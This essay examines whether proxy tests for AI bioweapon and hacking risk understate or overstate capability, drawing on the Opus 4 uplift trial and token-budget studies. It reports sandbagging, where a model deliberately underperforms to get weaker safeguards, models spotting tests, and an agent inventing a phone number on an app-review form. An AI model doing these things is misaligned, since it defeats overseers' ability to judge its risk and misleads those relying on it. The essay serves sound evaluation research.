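# How reliable early estimates of AI capability risk are when they rest on proxy tests

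## What an early capability-risk estimate is and how it can be wrong

An early capability-risk estimate is a judgement of how dangerous an AI model is, or soon will be, made before the harm has happened. Companies, governments and researchers make these estimates about biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. They can seldom measure the outcome directly, because that would cost too much, take too long or hurt someone, so they rely on proxy evaluations. These are tests that stand in for the outcome, such as a set of virology questions in place of laboratory work.

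The US company Anthropic used one such estimate to help decide how to release its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. It wanted to know whether the model would help people with basic technical training obtain a biological weapon. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. The control group had ordinary internet resources, and another group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio that Anthropic reported as 2.53. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

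Anthropic's threat analysis treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable risk and 5 or more as significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger. Other tests supported that judgment, and Anthropic explained it by saying that the new model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic released Opus 4 under "ASL-3", the stricter safeguards its own policy requires above a certain level of capability, called a capability threshold. These included filters to block a narrow class of weapons-related answers and more than 100 security controls to protect the trained model's files.

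Anthropic also wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, and that it might remove them if later tests showed that the model did not. In a precautionary classification like this one, the developer treats a model as over the threshold because it cannot rule out that the model is. A later finding that Opus 4 fell short would not make the classification false, since Anthropic never claimed that the model had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, judged the decision largely justified. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that their models would give novices meaningful help.

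### From a score to a probability of harm

The plan-writing trial produced a score, which was several steps removed from what Anthropic needed to know. A score is evidence about capability, meaning what a model can do when it is well set up and given enough resources. Capability matters for misuse through uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. If today's model gives too little uplift to matter, someone has to estimate when a later one will give more. The last step is to estimate the probability that anyone suffers harm. NTI (2026), in its outline for an international working group on biological evaluations, notes that these tests can support conclusions about capability, safeguards or uplift, but that none directly measures biological risk.

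Uplift has a simple formula. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

A U of 1 means the AI gave no help. If people alone score zero and people with AI do not, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a wholly new ability. They like the ratio because it has no units, so it can be compared across different tasks. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the control group's score limits how high U can go. With a control group at 25%, a perfect score gives a ratio of 4, so no model could have reached Anthropic's upper threshold of 5 in that trial, however dangerous it was.

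A hypothetical example shows how each step of an estimate can introduce error. An evaluator wants to know whether a model will help small criminal groups shut down water utilities. She gives it 100 hacking exercises and it solves 30, but this score is too high because 10 of the 30 had published solutions in the model's training data. She then takes 30% as the model's capability, which is too low because she stopped each attempt after an hour, and the model would have solved 50 with a full day. Next she recruits novices, and those with the model finish twice as many exercises as those without it. That advantage might disappear in a real intrusion, which takes weeks and gives the intruder no guidance on what to look for, while her exercises take an afternoon and have a known answer. It might also grow, because her novices had an hour's practice with the model and a criminal can have months.

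She decides that this model poses no great danger and asks when a later one will. The present model can manage tasks that take a professional 2 hours, and she estimates that a real attack would take 32 hours, which is four doublings longer. The dangerous model is then four years away if the manageable length doubles every year, or two years away if it doubles every six months. She also assumes that ten groups a year will try an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, which makes the chance of at least one success about 10% a year, compared with 1% if only one group tries.

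These errors multiply, and some of them cancel. Her final figure could be about right even if every step is wrong, so a forecast of harm that comes true is weak evidence for the method behind it. For the dispute over early estimates, it matters more that even if test scores understate capability, the estimate of harm may still be far too high because of a mistake about attackers.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results before release and its behaviour in the world. They say the gap arises because many tests do not measure the skill they are named for, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot foresee every way in which a model will fail. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than ordinary versions to make errors such as giving unsafe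 medical advice, even though their benchmark scores were similar.

### Why "conservative" misleads

People who defend an estimate often call it conservative. To a safety engineer, a conservative estimate is one that, if wrong, overstates the danger. Anthropic used the word in roughly this sense when it kept a similar threshold for the written task "to be conservative" about ruling danger out. It did so even though it regarded written plans as a much weaker proxy than a real attempt, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence.

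By "conservative", a forecaster may mean something close to the opposite. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, first defined a conservative forecast narrowly, as one that predicts less change when the future is uncertain. They found that this definition contradicts itself when the evidence favours a large change. For example, a poor country that has just removed many barriers to trade and investment should be expected to grow faster, and a forecaster who lowers the growth forecast to be conservative is ignoring what is known. They therefore redefined a conservative forecast as one consistent with all available knowledge about the situation and forecasting methods. *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, a published reply, supported several of their principles but warned that the word "conservative" may cause misunderstandings.

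The word "conservative" causes misunderstandings in AI evaluation too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent models solve more hacking tasks when they have a larger token budget, the amount of text a model may read and produce while working. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concluded that earlier estimates at lower budgets "would be too conservative", meaning that they understated what the models could do. Anthropic's engineers would probably not have called such estimates conservative. Similarly, suppose a trend in the water utilities example puts the dangerous model two years away. If a forecaster and a safety engineer distrust the trend equally, the forecaster might say four years and the engineer one, and both would call their answer conservative.

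An estimate errs low if it is below what better data later show, and errs high if it is above. When the estimate is a date, the terms refer to the capability expected by a given day, so a forecast that puts a dangerous model in 2030 errs low if the model arrives in 2028. The terms describe the estimate, not the decision someone made using it. For example, Anthropic was cautious in how it interpreted the ratio of 2.53, but the ratio itself could err low or high.

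### Bias, noise and changed numbers

A single estimate that is too low is weak evidence about the method that produced it, because the error could come from noise or bias. Noise scatters results in both directions, while bias pushes them in the same direction every time. Evaluators can reduce noise by averaging repeated measurements, but this does not reduce bias.

The Opus 4 trial was noisy. Anthropic gave both averages with a margin of 13 percentage points. If that margin is the uncertainty of each average, the ratio between them could be anywhere from about 1.3 (50 over 38) to 6.3 (76 over 12). If it is the spread among participants, the uncertainty of each average is only about 4 points for a group of nine, and the ratio ranges from roughly 2.0 to 3.3. Both ranges include the 2.8 threshold, which helps explain why Anthropic would not rule the danger out. Human grading adds more noise.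 On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 and the older Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18, but Anthropic considered the scoring too unreliable to depend on.

Variation in scores that looks like noise can also come from a choice about what to measure. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. The best-of-30 score is the better guide for tasks where the attacker can check the answer, such as by testing whether a piece of code runs.

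Capping a model's token budget biases its score downward. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Repeating the test a thousand times at 10 million would have made the score more precise but no closer to the score at 50 million. Leaked answers bias scores upward. Anthropic noticed that models could do very well on some computational biology tasks by finding results in the literature instead of carrying out the analysis. A few striking misses in one direction can't show whether early estimates are too high or too low overall. That requires many early estimates, each compared with a reference measure, which is the better data against which an estimate is checked.

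Revising the estimate for one model is different from measuring progress by a newer model. In the plan-writing trial, the ratio for Sonnet 3.7 was first 2.1, according to Vaccaro and colleagues' table of published trials. Deloitte then updated its rubric, and the ratio for the same model was revised to 1.53. If the newer rubric is better, the first figure was too high. The rise from 1.53 to Opus 4's 2.53 is progress by a newer model, and is not evidence that the estimate for Sonnet 3.7 was wrong. Someone who missed the change of rubric and compared 2.1 with 2.53 would have seen a gain of about 20% between the two models, when the gain under the updated rubric was 65%.

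Critics make the same mistake on a larger scale when they cite a 2026 model as proof that testers underrated the models of 2025. If a tester said in 2025 that a certain model could not do a task, the tester was wrong only if that same model can do it, perhaps with better prompting or a larger budget. A newer model's success does count against a forecast if the forecast was about models of that date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then came in well above both trend lines. Their results show that both trends were too low as predictions of those models, though AISI left open whether a new, faster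 trend had begun. They do not show that AISI had mismeasured any earlier model.

### What counts as better data

We can judge an estimate wrong only by comparing it with more trustworthy evidence. For biological risk, SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence in four tiers. SecureBio builds tests for AI models, and its post defends such tests, but it places them in the second-lowest tier.

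The lowest tier of evidence is theoretical argument, which draws on the history of failed weapons programmes, interviews with experts, and comparison with fields where AI already helps. It costs little and brought the subject early attention and money, but it rarely persuades sceptics. The next tier is tests of the model. Developing a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on each new model costs a fraction of that. SecureBio likens these tests to laboratory studies of a drug before any patient takes it. They can underestimate a model's ability when testers draw out too little of it, and overestimate it when answers leak. It is also not well understood how a score relates to harm.

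The next level up is real-world trials, in which people attempt actual laboratory work with and without AI. A trial large enough to detect an effect costs millions of dollars because it needs many participants, laboratory space and time. SecureBio considers only one trial so far large enough, a wet-lab trial from 2025. A trial's design can also hide an effect. The task may be too hard for everyone, the trial may be too short, or the control group may be getting AI help through ordinary software. Readers may then take a null result to mean there is no risk, when the trial could not have detected it. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Most published trials fall far short of that, and several had 10 or fewer people in each group.

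Trials also go out of date. SecureBio thinks researchers might run one a year, while new models appear every few months, so the result usually concerns a model that developers have already replaced. The result can still show whether the cheaper proxy test was right about that model. SecureBio hopes to find test results that track uplift closely enough to make some trials unnecessary.

The top tier consists of actual incidents and near misses. Even these might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attack would have failed without AI. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who were already almost capable of an attack and got a little extra help, which is the hardest case to prove. Investigators spent years on the anthrax letters in the United States and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, without also having to determine what a chatbot had contributed.

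## Three views on which way early estimates err

Governments and companies usually have to act on test scores before a large trial or incident can correct them, so it matters which way the scores tend to be wrong. Some people who study AI evaluation think early estimates mostly err low, some think they mostly err high, and others think the direction depends on the test and the outcome it stands in for. Hardly anyone holds one of these views without reservations. AISI has warned that capped tests understate what models can do, yet three of its researchers co-wrote a paper arguing that test scores can be wrong in either direction. Their co-authors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who distrust numerical forecasts of human extinction from AI.

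### The case that estimates err low

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Much of their 2024 paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, rests on the claim that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. They argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. If a model fails to break into a practice server, for example, its testers know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time they gave it.

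A model that fails a test may pass it with better elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to get its best performance. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type in one test and 71% when other researchers gave it better tools. They conclude that failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

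Limits on how many tokens a model may use are a common reason that tests understate its capability. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes capability as a curve that rises with the amount of computing a model may use. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. Serious attacks tend to be long, so the budget understates the most dangerous capabilities the most. AISI adds that newer models gain more from a bigger budget, so the same cap may understate their capability by more. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, liken capped tests to assessing a human expert under severe time pressure.

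Testers can also miss capability for simpler reasons. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises companies for sometimes withholding crucial tools from the model they are testing. In an earlier post about reading test transcripts, AISI warned that a bug in the test can stop a model from finishing a task it could otherwise do. Some capabilities are never tested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis covering many models, left out the automation of biological experiments and the use of language models with specialised biology software. It acknowledged that such limits may lead it to underestimate the risks.

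A model could also score low on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Barnett and Thiergart worry about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms so that its developers apply weaker safeguards. Developers can try to prevent this by training the model on examples of the dangerous task, but that works only if humans have such examples, and they would have none for a kind of attack that nobody has invented yet.

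After release, users have months to improve on what the testers did by writing better prompts, building new tools or, if they have the model's weights, training it further. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers systems that keep learning while people use them. Such a system may gain skills after its tests, and the same learning may gradually overwrite the training that made it refuse harmful requests. An estimate that was accurate at release would then become too low.

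Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they assume that biological work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and struggle to put into words. Many biosecurity specialists hold this belief, which implies that a chatbot's written advice should help a novice only a little. Brent and McKelvey describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and they argue that language models can put into words much of what such a project requires. The example shows that a determined individual can succeed at hard technical work, but not how often people do, since case studies seldom cover those who tried and gave up.

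Forecasts may also err low. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that she made a forecast for software tasks in January 2026 and thought it much too low by March. She had started from the growth rate since 2019 and allowed only a little for signs that progress had sped up.

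Cotra gives another reason a steady trend might mislead. Several people can rarely share the work of fixing one bug, but companies routinely split a year-long software project into pieces. If AI agents could reliably finish 80-hour jobs, teams of them might make progress on projects of any size. A forecaster who extended the trend one doubling at a time would then predict progress far too slowly. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a large project cleanly may itself take months and requires understanding the whole project.

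Developers hope that warning signs will make up for poor forecasts. They test for an easier "precursor" skill that should appear before the dangerous one, and they treat a model without the precursor as safe to develop further. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two skills might appear together if the same improvement in training causes both. The gap between them might also be shorter than the interval between tests.

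Together, these arguments make it hard to trust a low score, but they are much less help in estimating how far the true figure lies above it. A lower bound of 30% is compatible with a true rate of 31% or 95%, and no low score can refute the claim that a better tester might have done more. AISI's proposal to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising makes that claim easier to check. However, McFadyen and colleagues caution that a score that has stopped rising may reflect either a real limit of the model or a restriction in the test.

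### The case that estimates err high

Passing a test proves skill only if the model worked out the answers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that when test questions leak into training data, known as contamination, scores systematically overstate capability and apparent progress diverges from real progress. As a test ages, its hardest unleaked questions provide a growing share of the useful information.

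Deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data can still leave near-duplicates, which can help a model on a test without giving it a broader skill. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes the resulting gains as "partially shallow" but not illusory. It also warns that readers could mistake its findings for a debunking and become complacent about AI's effects.

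Developers' training methods can have the same effect even when nothing has leaked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain how this happens with AI in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Developers increasingly train models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. Both this training and good tests need tasks with a clear goal and an automatic way to mark the result, so training exercises come to resemble test questions, and keeping the questions secret offers less protection than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues also note that a habit of always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at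 supporting doctors' decisions.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes this criticism furthest. It says that the evidence for general capabilities in language models "depends entirely on the validity of the benchmarks", and finds substantial reason to doubt it. Its example compares two software tests. Models scored above 70% on the first, which used public code. When the second test, which included private code, came out, comparable models scored about 23% on it. The paper concedes that the second test also had longer and harder tasks, so leakage explains only part of the gap. Even if all the benchmarks were invalid, some evidence would remain, since people also see what models do in ordinary use.

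Test tasks are also tidier than real ones. Bengio and colleagues note that the software tasks behind time-horizon forecasts usually don't involve limited resources, missing information or coordination with others. A model with 90% accuracy on a programming test may still be unable to build a working application. AI researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change improved a model. An estimate based on short exercises with quick feedback leaves out much of this work.

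In biology, the objection is partly that an attack requires physical work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a biological attack as a chain from intention to released pathogen, with information near the start. An attacker also needs materials, laboratory skills and equipment. The paper concludes that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk, and it asks researchers to study the whole chain. It dates from December 2024, before the large wet-lab trial of 2025.

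A model can provide large uplift even when an attack depends on a chain of steps. Suppose that 10% of would-be attackers can write a sound plan and 5% of those can do the laboratory work, so 0.5% succeed. If a model raises the share with a sound plan to 40%, and the people it helps are as good in the laboratory as the others, 2% succeed, which is four times as many. But if none of the people it helps can do the laboratory work, the rate stays at 0.5%. A large uplift in planning is therefore misleading mainly when the people the model helps would fail later anyway.

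Ho and Berg (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, give reasons to think early estimates might overstate the risk. Written tests barely measure the physical side of tacit knowledge, such as skill with laboratory techniques, and they mostly ignore the difficulty of getting access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg do not fully endorse these objections, because expert virologists don't rank physical skill clearly above the other obstacles, and people worried about AI could reply that many people already have access to laboratories. They consider a poor score on a biology test reassuring but a good score highly ambiguous.

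### The case that the direction depends on the test

Barnett and Thiergart treat a success as conclusive and a failure as weak evidence, but their question is only whether the model can do the task in the test, which a genuine pass settles. Ho and Berg seem to say the reverse, but they are asking whether an amateur could use the model to make a weapon. Even a genuine pass leaves that open, because the amateur would still have to do the rest of the work. A failure would be reassuring if the tested skill were necessary for the attack, the testers had drawn out everything the model could do, and the attacker had no other source of help.

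The same score can therefore underestimate a model's capability and overestimate its danger. Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally that a benchmark score mixes the skill evaluators care about with accidents of the test environment, and that whether the score is too high or too low depends on how that environment differs from the real world. Easy, tidy tasks raise the score, while websites that block automated visitors or limits on how many requests a model may send lower it.

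Kapoor and colleagues give three more reasons why scores can be too low. A tester can't spend the thousands of dollars it can take to get a model's best work on each of several hundred tasks. Large sets of tasks also measure average performance, while an early warning depends on what a model can do at its best, since what works only in favourable conditions today may soon work routinely. Finally, a person can clear an irrelevant obstacle for a model in a single experiment but can't watch over hundreds of automated runs.

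Their own trial illustrates both kinds of error. They asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded after five human interventions. Apple's rules or a software crash made four of them necessary, and only one resulted from a weakness of the agent, which had lost track of login details. A strict automated test might have failed the whole attempt the first time the agent was blocked. A test that checked only whether the app was published would have scored it as a complete success, even though the app's sound switch did nothing and the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form.

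Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluations" for trials like this, in which an agent attempts a long, messy, realistic task and people assess the attempt by reading detailed records of what the agent did. They want these evaluations used alongside benchmarks, but acknowledge the drawbacks. A single success shows that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. An agent with internet access may find a ready-made solution instead of working one out. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much of the achievement was the agent's.

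Flaws in a benchmark are hard to repair as testers find them, because many appear only when a more capable model finds a shortcut. Testers who correct the benchmark must then either rerun all the older models or give up the comparison between old and new models that made it useful.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) say in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that tests in which a model answers each question once could systematically underestimate or overestimate what people achieve with it. They could underestimate it because a person can question several models for hours, compare their answers and correct a plan. They could overestimate it because the same person may ask poor questions or ignore good advice. Novices in the study often did worse than the models working alone.

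Marking errors can also push scores either way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that people sometimes record the wrong answer as correct. This lowers the score of a model that answers properly and raises the score of one that has memorised the error. Developers' incentives vary by test. A high score on a programming benchmark attracts customers, but Ho and Berg observe that the same developer may have reason to test too little for biological risk, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Commercial pressure could thus push programming scores up and biology scores down.

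Better evidence can have similar problems. Ho and Berg expect a laboratory trial to overstate uplift if the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get, and to understate it if the participants are less determined than an attacker. A test score corrected against such a trial may therefore still give a wrong estimate of the harm.

If the direction of error is uncertain, an unchecked estimate deserves little weight, however precise it is. Narayanan and Kapoor say this about estimates of human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026. They argue that probabilities carry no authority unless past cases or a validated model support them. They favor quantitative forecasting in general and object to extinction estimates mainly as a basis for public policy, so applying their standard to every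 early estimate from a proxy test goes further than they do. The standard is easier to meet for proxy tests, because testers can rerun a model with a larger budget or compare its score with the results of a trial.

The view that early estimates have no fixed direction of error is useful only if it can predict the direction for a given test. It can in some cases: a capped budget tends to make estimates too low, and leaked answers tend to make them too high. If nearly all estimates were later corrected upward, whatever the test, the people who say early estimates err low would be right.

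### What each view predicts

The table shows what better data should reveal at each step if each view is right.

| Step | Estimates err low | Estimates err high | Direction depends on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From test score to capability | The same model does better with more tokens, better tools or further training | The same model does worse on new questions and messier tasks | Scores rise where a cap held them down and fall where answers had leaked |
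| From capability to uplift | Users achieve more as they gain practice, and written advice replaces much of the missing expertise | Gains on written tests shrink when people need physical skills, equipment or colleagues | The result changes with the user, the task and the length of the trial |
| From present capability to dates | Dangerous capabilities arrive before the forecast date | Scores reach the forecast level on time, but the real capability comes later | Forecasts miss on both sides, depending on the measure they extend |
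| From uplift to probability of harm | Attackers find methods that evaluators had not considered | Few attackers complete every step, so harm is rarer than the estimate | Estimates vary widely, and nobody can say which is right without outcomes to check them |

At the first step, much depends on whether testers or attackers are better at drawing out a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle measure the misuse risk of an existing model if the testers were better. Testers can use a version without safeguards and train it for the dangerous task, which most amateurs cannot do. A foreign government with a stolen copy might match or surpass the testers. A low score could therefore be a fair guide to what a lone amateur can do with the model but seriously underestimate what a state can do. The argument that scores err low is stronger still for a model acting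 on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester had drawn out.

Views on uplift differ over what currently stops would-be attackers. If they mainly lack information and help solving problems, a model that does well on written tests may remove their main obstacle. If they lack hands-on skill or a laboratory, even a model with a perfect score would help them little. A trial could show what stops people by recording where participants with and without AI get stuck, as well as how many finish.

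For dates, it matters whether the measurement error stays constant or grows. If $h$ is the task length a model can manage today, $H$ is the length needed for a dangerous attack and $D$ is the doubling time, the wait is

$$T = D \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

In the water utilities example, going from 2 hours to 32 takes four doublings, or two years at one doubling every six months. If the tests had overstated today's task length fourfold, the true figure would be half an hour, and the attack would be six doublings, or three years, away. This large measurement error would therefore change the date by only a year. A twofold error in the doubling time matters more, because it can double the wait to four years.

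AISI claims that budget caps hide more of what newer models can do, which implies that the measured doubling time is too long. *The Benchmark Ceiling* claims that contamination inflates apparent progress, which suggests that the measured doubling time is too short. Both claims could be true, on different tests or on the same one. To separate the two effects, evaluators would have to run old and new models with large budgets on questions that neither had seen.

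The remaining disagreement is about how to act on an estimate nobody has checked. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers risk underestimating capabilities that are emerging fast, or overreacting to advances that may never translate into practical use. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about restrictions on openly released models, because a government that imposes them owes an explanation to the people they burden. Barnett and Thiergart worry more about waiting for a test to reveal a problem. Ho and Berg's position is compatible with both concerns. They thought the biology tests were weak evidence that amateurs could build a weapon, but they supported Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 4 because the same tests could not rule it out.

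## Whether test scores understate what a model can do

The step from test score to capability is the easiest to check of the steps between a score and an estimate of harm. Testers can give the same model better tools or more money and see whether it does better, without having to recruit novices or wait for an attack.

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which language models did poorly. That June, Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, re-ran two groups of the tests under the name Project Naptime. They gave the models some of what a human researcher would have, including a debugger, a way to run short scripts and room to reason at length. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the other. The new top scores credit the best of repeated attempts, so better tools explain only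 part of the rise. Still, the original scores had greatly understated what the models could do on those tests. Glazunov and Brand also warned that solving isolated puzzles is a long way from doing security research on real software without help, so even the higher scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform against real targets.

### Why a cap gives a lower bound

Later re-tests have mostly changed the token budget. Suppose a model would need $T$ tokens to finish a task. A test with a cap of $B$ tokens records a success only if $T$ is no larger than $B$, so the score is

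$$S(B) = \Pr(T \le B)$$

Raising $B$ can add successes and can't remove any, which is why a capped score is a lower bound.

AISI found that the success rate on its hacking tasks rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. In its example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, so a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would report roughly 17.5%. A developer whose policy required stronger safeguards at 20% would then have released the model without them.

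Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the steady climb in scores by looking at tasks one at a time. A given model tends to finish a given task within a fairly narrow range of token counts. That range differs between tasks, so each increase in the token budget lets the model finish a few more of them, and the average score rises smoothly. 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But new models also solve new tasks that are hard to predict from older models' results, so runs with small token budgets can't replace runs with large ones.

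The rule that a bigger budget never lowers the score holds partly because of how testers mark answers. McFadyen and colleagues credit a run with the best answer the model submits at any point. When they counted only the first or last answer from models that got no feedback, success rates fell on most of their tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Like the best-of-30 score for Opus 4, best-answer marking overstates how useful a model would be to someone who can't check its answers and has to rely on the last one.

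### What larger budgets revealed

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran the broadest test of budgets so far. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each submission was correct, and five times without. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long for their context window, and could submit up to 999 answers. They also included two sets of hacking results that AISI had already collected, which brought the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

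The table shows the average gain on the five public benchmarks when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the study's cap. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which uses its own point scale. The last column divides each gain by the size of the budget increase, because the increases varied widely.

| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget | Raised to | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
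|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks done by typed command | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

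McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little left to gain. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but on TerminalBench all six models were still improving at the cap, and the budget had risen by barely more than a third. If the TerminalBench curve kept its slope, a tenfold increase in budget would add about nine points. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

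The two large gains are less certain than they look. McFadyen and colleagues give margins of error of 11.0 and 10.4 points, nearly as big as the gains. They used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so one extra problem solved is worth more than eight points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. Few people with a hard question have that feedback to tell them when to stop.

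The AI Security Institute's summary of this work gives larger figures that are easy to misread. It reports gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam from 1 million to 5 million. It doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. The 22% must be relative if it is an average over the same models, because their average gain over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was 11.9 points, so the gain above 1 million tokens can't have been 22 points. A relative gain of 22% that ended at the models' average of about 42% would be 7 or 8 points. The 25% is probably relative too. It is also measured from 1 million tokens, well below the top of the usual range, which helps explain why it is so much larger than the software gains in the table.

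The evidence that token caps hide capability is stronger for hacking. AISI's suite has 71 short puzzles, and all ten models tested on it were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The 8% of tasks that models solved only with more than 10 million tokens would be about six puzzles. AISI also built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, where an intruder has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it on less than 30 million tokens. Three of the five models in the study were still improving on it at the cap of 100 million. The oldest had levelled off at a low score and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one.

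Scores depend on how testers divide a budget as well as on its size. Ten short runs gave better results on average than one long run with the same total budget, especially on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. Testers who keep using many short attempts may therefore underrate the newest models most.

Readers often can't tell whether any of this affects a published score. McFadyen and colleagues looked through 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit, though it would be easy to report.

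### Where more tokens stop helping

Before AISI's study, a common view was that extra tokens soon stop helping. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Thiergart work, holds that returns diminish and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Diminishing returns are compatible with AISI's results. If every doubling adds 5 points, going from 1 million tokens to 2 million adds as much as going from 2 million to 4 million, so each extra token adds less. The disagreement is over whether performance levels off, and at what point. MIRI's trend line averages the ten best models at each level of spending, so it doesn't show how one model's performance changes as its budget grows.

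*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four individual systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept finding better solutions across the whole range, but toward the top each tenfold increase helped less than the one before, and a long run had no growing advantage over many fresh starts. METR (2026) draws agents' performance curves as flattening sooner than people's on most present-day tasks. If that is right, a small budget can understate an agent's ability yet make the agent look too strong in comparison with people who were also short of time.

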